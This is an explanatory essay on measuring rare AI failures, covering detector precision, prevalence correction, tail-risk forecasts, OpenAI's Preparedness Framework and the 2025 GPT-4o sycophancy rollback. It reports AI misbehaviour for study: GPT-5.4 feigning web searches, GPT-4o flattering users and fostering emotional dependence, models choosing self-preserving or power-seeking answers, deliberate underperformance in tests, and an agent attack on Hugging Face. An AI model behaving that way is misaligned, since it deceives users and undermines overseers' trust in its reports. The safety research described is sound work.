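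OpenAI's own figures show that a targeted test may reveal little about how often a model fails in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT traffic with the company's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. On extremist content, the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking models all had a failure rate of 0.0% in these tests. In live traffic, an automated grader found 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 failures per 100,000 replies respectively. The live rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 with no change in the test result.

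In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues instead take real conversations with the previous model, delete the last reply, and have the new model write another. This makes the prompts much more realistic. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and it did so 21 times as often as forecast (35.2 against 1.7 per 100,000 replies). The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

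Even with realistic prompts, testing needs a large sample. The researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. If one example were enough to recognise a new behaviour, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 233,000. But the researchers assumed they would need ten examples, and allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, or about 20 examples in 700,000 replies.

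### Finding a rare harm in live traffic

After release, a developer has too many conversations to read, so it uses an automated detector to flag suspicious ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a certain harm or warning sign. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar rate, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. Suppose also that the detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

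A million conversations would include 100 real cases, and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags would be real, a precision of 0.94%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

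Even if the detector caught every real case, precision would still be only 0.99%, because harmless conversations are so numerous that they produce nearly all the flags. For half the flags to be real, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.99%. A developer can usually raise specificity by making the detector stricter, but it then misses more real cases. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

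A second detector can help by reviewing the 10,094 flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, raising precision to 47%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because two language models may well misclassify the same joke or piece of fiction.

How much precision a developer needs depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to a hundred people who don't need it may be reasonable if it also reaches one who does, but suspending a hundred innocent users' accounts would be much harder to defend.

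### Estimating how common the harm is

The detector in this example flags 1.01% of conversations, while the true prevalence is 0.01%. A developer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate the problem a hundredfold.

The standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen, starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

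*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to rearrange this to obtain the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the calculation is (0.010094 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.000094 ÷ 0.94, which gives the correct answer of 0.01%. The formula fails if sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, because the detector then flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate and its flags carry no information.

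The correction works well for fairly common harms. The grader in the first section flagged 5% of conversations when the true prevalence was 2%, and the formula corrects this to exactly 2%. If the grader's true specificity were 0.1 percentage points lower than the developer believed, the estimate would rise only to 2.2%.

The same small mistake makes the estimate for a rare harm far too high or too low. Suppose the true prevalence is still 0.01%, and the developer still believes the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The detector now flags 95 real cases and 10,999 harmless conversations per million, or 1.1094%. The developer's estimate is (0.011094 − 0.01) ÷ 0.94, or about 0.12%, which is nearly 12 times the true figure. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives about −0.10%, which is impossible for a prevalence.

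Few developers could measure specificity accurately enough to avoid this. Checking the detector on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the prevalence. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 3.8 million conversations. The correction also requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the given application, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes, and an estimate may stop being accurate when traffic changes. If thousands of students start asking for help with essays on *Hamlet*, for example, a suicide detector may raise more false alarms even if users' wellbeing hasn't changed.

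Trends are hard to detect for the same reason. If the harm doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% of conversations, the flagged share would rise only from 1.01% to 1.02%.

It is more robust to have people review a random sample of the flags and measure precision directly. Prevalence is then the flagged share times precision, divided by sensitivity. This estimate doesn't depend on specificity, but reviewers would find only about nine real cases in every 1,000 flags. They would still need to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the five cases the detector missed are among nearly 990,000 unflagged conversations.

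### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer who can't run 300,000 prompts can still learn from how close the model came to failing on the prompts they did run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. With one reply per request and the randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

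The automated judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use these probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment:

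1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest represents roughly the riskiest 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest the riskiest 1 in 100.
4. Plot the logarithm of these proportions against the scores and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line for many kinds of data.
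5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, such as the riskiest 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest has 1 in 10⁴. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Here it shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78. Without having seen a harmful reply, the developer could therefore forecast that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would produce the behaviour about 1 time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

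The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets a single reply. That chance may be high even if no prompt is especially risky. With 100,000 prompts that each fail 1 time in 100,000, it is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would reply with a particular sentence containing the harmful information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of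 the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases where developers most need a forecast, when no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability of such an answer above 50%.

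Errors this large make the method unsuitable for certifying that a failure rate is acceptably low. It is more useful as a warning that failures absent from a test may appear at a larger scale. The experiments also used deployments at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion messages is a millionfold increase.

### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The line has to stay straight up to deployment scale, and the small test has to include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. The second assumption depends on sample size. If the most dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 messages, a test of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts, and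 the forecast may be far too low.

The researchers tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but these errors are a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts based on real users' prompts.

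Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, for example if the model leaks the password later in its reply.

Other recent work estimates small probabilities from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its replies, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a reply. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing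 such a reply. But they also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a rare event happens by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, 1 in 10 long replies is very long, and 1 in 10 very long replies is extremely long, then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. The method needs as few as 200 replies and no access to the model's internals. However, it generates artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates vary substantially depending on which model supplies it. The researchers caution against reading the estimates as rates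 in actual use.

### Rare harms and cumulative harms

All of these methods depend on someone being able to judge whether a reply is bad. They work for rare, severe harms, such as a death caused by one wrong answer about a drug dose. They also work when heavy use raises one person's chance of getting a rare bad reply. If 1 in 100,000 replies is bad, someone who sends 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year, has about a 7% chance of getting at least one bad reply in a year. A developer can find that risk by counting bad replies and calculating the rate per user as well as per message.

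A cumulative harm, such as a user's gradual withdrawal from her friends, can develop even if no single reply is bad. A developer that graded 300,000 replies from conversations like hers and found nothing wrong could correctly conclude that fewer than 1 in 100,000 were bad, but the grading would not have measured her isolation.

Cumulative harms may not be rare. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's daily users lose touch with their friends within six months, compared with 10% of similar people who don't use it. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than 300,000 prompts, but the researchers would have to follow people for six months. They would also need a fair comparison group, because most of the users who lost touch with their friends would have done so anyway.

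Williams, Sheahan and colleagues included emotional reliance among the behaviours they forecast for GPT-5.4. They predicted 10.6 failures per 100,000 replies and later measured 32.1. Their graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, so even a perfect forecast would have shown only how many replies encouraged dependence and left the number of dependent users unknown. The researchers report that simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but those were estimates of how often single replies fail.

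## How does a risk that is not measured end up without a mitigation?

A manager can act on a figure such as OpenAI's 32.1 replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance only if someone has already decided what rate is too high, who has to respond and how. Companies make many of these decisions long before a release, when they choose which risks to track. If a company leaves out a risk at that stage, it will probably have no test, limit or safeguard ready for it.

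### From a list of risks to a launch decision

Suppose the imaginary developer from the first section has a release policy that tracks three risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and forbidden content in replies about self-harm. Each risk has a test, a limit and a manager responsible for the result. For example, if a model exceeds the limit on cyberattacks, the developer must restrict access to it and assign ten engineers to monitor its use. The tests are launch-blocking, meaning the developer can't release a model that fails one of them.

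The developer also runs tests whose results it tracks but does not use to block a launch. One measures how often the model flatters people, and the figure has risen from 4% of replies to 7%. This test may be just as accurate as the launch-blocking ones, but anyone who wants to delay a release because the figure got worse has to convince everyone else, whereas a manager who wants to release a model that failed a launch-blocking test has to justify an exception.

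At the release meeting, the new model is within all three limits, and in an A/B test its users came back 3% more often. A psychiatrist who has spent two days with the model says it seems too eager to become a person's only friend. She has no failure rate for this behaviour, no comparison with the previous model, and no limit to judge it against. The finance team can estimate what a month's delay would cost, but nobody can estimate how much harm it would prevent. The developer releases the model, much as OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025 after giving favourable results more weight than some testers' doubts.

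This can happen even when everyone at the meeting is careful. Because there is no budget for studying the risk the psychiatrist raised, no one develops a test for it before the next release, and she will have no more evidence then than she had this time.

Some risks are missing from a company's list because nobody thought of them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Other risks are missing because the company considered them and decided they didn't qualify. OpenAI has published the rules it uses to decide this.

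### Tracked risks and thresholds at OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. The company introduced it in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on "severe harm". By this OpenAI means an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

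- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the level in the definition.
- Net new: people could not already cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

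Under the second criterion, the lack of a good test is a reason not to track a risk. OpenAI can still place such a risk in a Research Category, where it promises to study how the harm might occur and to develop better tests. It has done this with nuclear and radiological weapons, which it can't fully study outside a classified setting.

Gradual harms will often fail the last criterion. If a chatbot draws a user away from her friends over six months, she may not notice the harm at first, and she might still be able to repair the friendships. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is another difficulty, because it doesn't specify whether separate injuries add up, or over what period. If heavy use of a chatbot caused one extra serious injury a year for every million users, there would be 500 injuries a year among 500 million users, and 2,000 in four years.

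| Status in the 2025 framework | Risks | What the framework provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Category | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Tests before each covered release, with safeguards or security controls at set thresholds |
| Research Category | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Research into threats and tests, and in some cases extra requirements once a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category |
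| Outside the framework | Persuasion | Usage rules, guidance on model behaviour and investigations of misuse |

Tracked Categories have two thresholds. A model with High capability would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development. The first version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in how it carried out the work.

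Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests in each Tracked Category. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

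### When safeguards depend on a test score

A model meets the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Automated tests can only approximate this, for instance by checking whether the model can solve problems that come up in a laboratory. If the tests have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure this help well, the decision about safeguards is unreliable too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without them, which is a reason to doubt written tests in particular.

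Chance can also affect which side of the threshold a model falls on when its score is close. Suppose a test has 100 questions and an indicative threshold of 70 correct answers. A model that can answer 72% of such questions has about a 29% chance of scoring below 70, and one that can answer 68% has about a 37% chance of scoring 70 or more. The two models are almost equally capable, but one may need a full set of safeguards while the other needs none. The Safety Advisory Group can reduce this problem by considering other evidence, as the framework allows.

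To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, uses the most capable settings, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI says it will either work around this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

A mistaken result can still affect later models. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, or trains a smaller model from it, the new version normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that OpenAI had updated its framework but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

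The safeguards a company applies can depend on whether a model may have crossed a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then required monitoring for all uses of Astra that involved tools, rather than only for certain kinds of training and evaluation as before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

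OpenAI took these first steps because Astra might be dangerous enough to count as Critical, even though OpenAI had not yet established that it was. In a Tracked Category, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be enough to justify safeguards. The psychiatrist at the imaginary meeting was also uncertain, but her company had no threshold for emotional reliance, so it could treat her uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

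When OpenAI explained why it had paused some training, it cited both the test results and an attack in July by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident can make a company act on a risk that has no threshold, but by then someone has usually been harmed.

### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion as a risk. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests, a threshold thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Tracked Categories and did not make it a Research Category.

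OpenAI gave two reasons. The framework is for severe harms, and the company judged that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria, though it did not specify which of the five they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. It also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional wellbeing. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said that the framework is meant for catastrophic risks and is "not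 the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

So persuasion still has mitigations, but they are no longer linked to the model's abilities. A ban on political campaigning can stay the same while models become much more persuasive, whereas a threshold would have required OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards once a model crossed it. The blogger thezvi accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding too.

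Persuasion can be measured, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI systems included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

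The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. The AI systems beat the top performers from a persuasion tournament for the general public by 5.6 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

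In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points afterwards. The researchers also tested a slower AI system, which took about as long to reply as a debater and wrote messages of about 51 words instead of nearly 300. It had no advantage over the coached debaters, which suggests that the AI systems won mainly by giving people more information in the same time.

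In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results don't prove that OpenAI was wrong about severity. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the experiments measured what a campaign or a fraudster could achieve with them rather than what happens in ordinary conversations. The participants had agreed to take part and had no reason to close the window when an argument annoyed them. They also only read text, which may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. The systems led expert debaters by a few points, which is far from being able to convince almost anyone of anything.

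But the experiments show that a threshold for persuasion is feasible. A company could, for example, require a safeguards review once a model outperformed elite debaters under fixed conditions. Several models have now done so, yet the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to respond to that result.

The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI used it to classify Astra. The company had said in August that it would revise the framework, but the changes it described concerned security, monitoring and alignment. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This separate document names harmful manipulation as a key risk category, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion, since honest arguments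 can also persuade people, but OpenAI now has to assess a risk close to the one its own criteria had excluded.

The Model Spec changed too when OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One value is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Some delay is understandable because the company has to train models on the new principles, but it also shows that a behavioural guideline, unlike a launch-blocking test, does not stop OpenAI from offering a model that falls short of it.

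### Which risks developers report measuring

Persuasion is one risk at one company, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for broader patterns in what developers report. They collected 186 reports that developers published at model release and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each source gave about seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the method behind the result.

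Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They included developers' reports because the developers had released a model, but they included most outside papers because those papers contained an evaluation of one of the seven impacts. Comparing categories is therefore more useful than comparing these two averages. The table below averages the researchers' quarterly figures for release reports, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

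| Category | All 186 release reports | 2018 to 2022 (27 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
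| Working conditions in data labelling and moderation | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

No category averages as high as 1, the score for a vague mention. Environmental reporting fell the most, although developers had shown in earlier years that they could do it. Part of the decline may come from a change in which developers release models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The overall trend for bias is less steady, since the average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

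The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One person at a company said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "not a priority right now" because of the political climate. Another interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it is already part of their models of corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance have less to do with their reputation.

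Ease of measurement also influences priorities. One interviewee thought that sensitive content gets more attention partly because people know more about how to measure it, while the other categories are "fairly nebulous". This can become self-reinforcing, because staff are drawn to risks that already have an established test and then improve it, which leaves the other risks looking too vague to fund. Some non-profit developers also don't have enough researchers to do the evaluations.

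A developer with a low score may have tested its model and kept the results private. One interviewee said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". When a company withholds results, its managers may know about the harm and be able to act on it, but customers and regulators can't check whether they did. Because the scores measure how fully a developer describes a test, a detailed account of a poor test could still earn a 3.

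The seven categories also leave out some harms. Reuel and colleagues limited the study to properties that developers can often assess before deployment. They excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use the model. Emotional reliance isn't one of the seven categories, so a developer could score 3 on all of them without testing for it.

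Published research shows a similar pattern. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Using a language model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on work done before deployment, namely making models follow human intentions and testing them. Their attention to bias, which the researchers class as a deployment issue, declined.

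The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects that matter once a model is in use, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and invented facts. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered them. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the neglect, since a company may not want to publicise problems with its own products. But universities don't sell chatbots, and their share was only slightly higher. Another explanation the researchers offer, which fits both groups better, is that outsiders rarely have access to the conversation logs and incident reports they would need to study these problems.

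Publications are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A keyword search can miss relevant papers, and the study excludes system cards, in which developers report test results for particular models. Companies also keep some findings internal. The study covers only the period up to March 2025, before the GPT-4o update drew attention to flattery and emotional reliance. The study is good evidence that the public knew little about deployed models at the time, but weaker evidence of how much the companies knew.

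### The case for requiring a number

Companies have good reasons to want a number before they restrict a model. If a company doesn't set criteria in advance, its managers could invoke a vague danger to delay a product they dislike and ignore the same danger in one they favour. A psychiatrist's impression may also depend on which conversations she happened to have. A published threshold lets outsiders check whether a decision followed the company's own rule.

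The restraint has limits in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 review of the new version, finds it clearer about how tests and mitigations fit together. But it objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. These conditions would not apply to a risk with no requirements, since OpenAI would have none to relax.

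Another reason is that people can imagine far more harms from a general-purpose model than any company could guard against. Suppose a developer has a list of 50 unmeasured concerns, of which five are real, and delays a release by a week to deal with each one. The release would be almost a year late, and the developer would have spent 45 of those weeks on problems that did not exist. OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve. Its experience with Astra shows that safeguards can be burdensome even when there is good evidence for them.

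Unnecessary safeguards can also block beneficial uses of a model. A biology student may lose access to legitimate help because a written test overstated how much the model could assist a novice. Restricting persuasion could do even more damage, because the same ability can help a chatbot talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or convince them to see a doctor. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, slowing an AI system down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over expert debaters. A developer that did this in every conversation would make its product worse for nearly everyone.

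These arguments are strongest against costly safeguards for poorly understood risks, and much weaker against studying those risks. The imaginary developer could give the psychiatrist two weeks to define the behaviour that worries her, then have clinicians compare 200 replies from the new model with 200 from the old one. If the behaviour was clearly more common in the new model, the developer could delay the release or start with a small group of users while it investigated. If the clinicians found no difference, it could launch on time and set a date to repeat the check with real conversations, since 200 replies would be too few to rule out a rare problem.

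## What happened when ChatGPT had no test for flattery or emotional dependence?

In April 2025, OpenAI faced much the same choice as the imaginary developer whose psychiatrist had doubts. A new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had good test results and favourable data from users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

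Most of what the public knows about this decision comes from two sources. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

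### The April 2025 update

OpenAI refines its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI scores the replies using a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

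Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for deception and invented facts too, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process.

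OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on users' ratings. If people reward flattery, both steps favour a flattering model, so the test could not have exposed the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulated conversations in 2024 that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, and Anthropic has since found a similar problem with user approval in real conversations.

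The only check that picked up the problem was OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem by name before the launch but had no measurement of it.

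OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

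By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company also said there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

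The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

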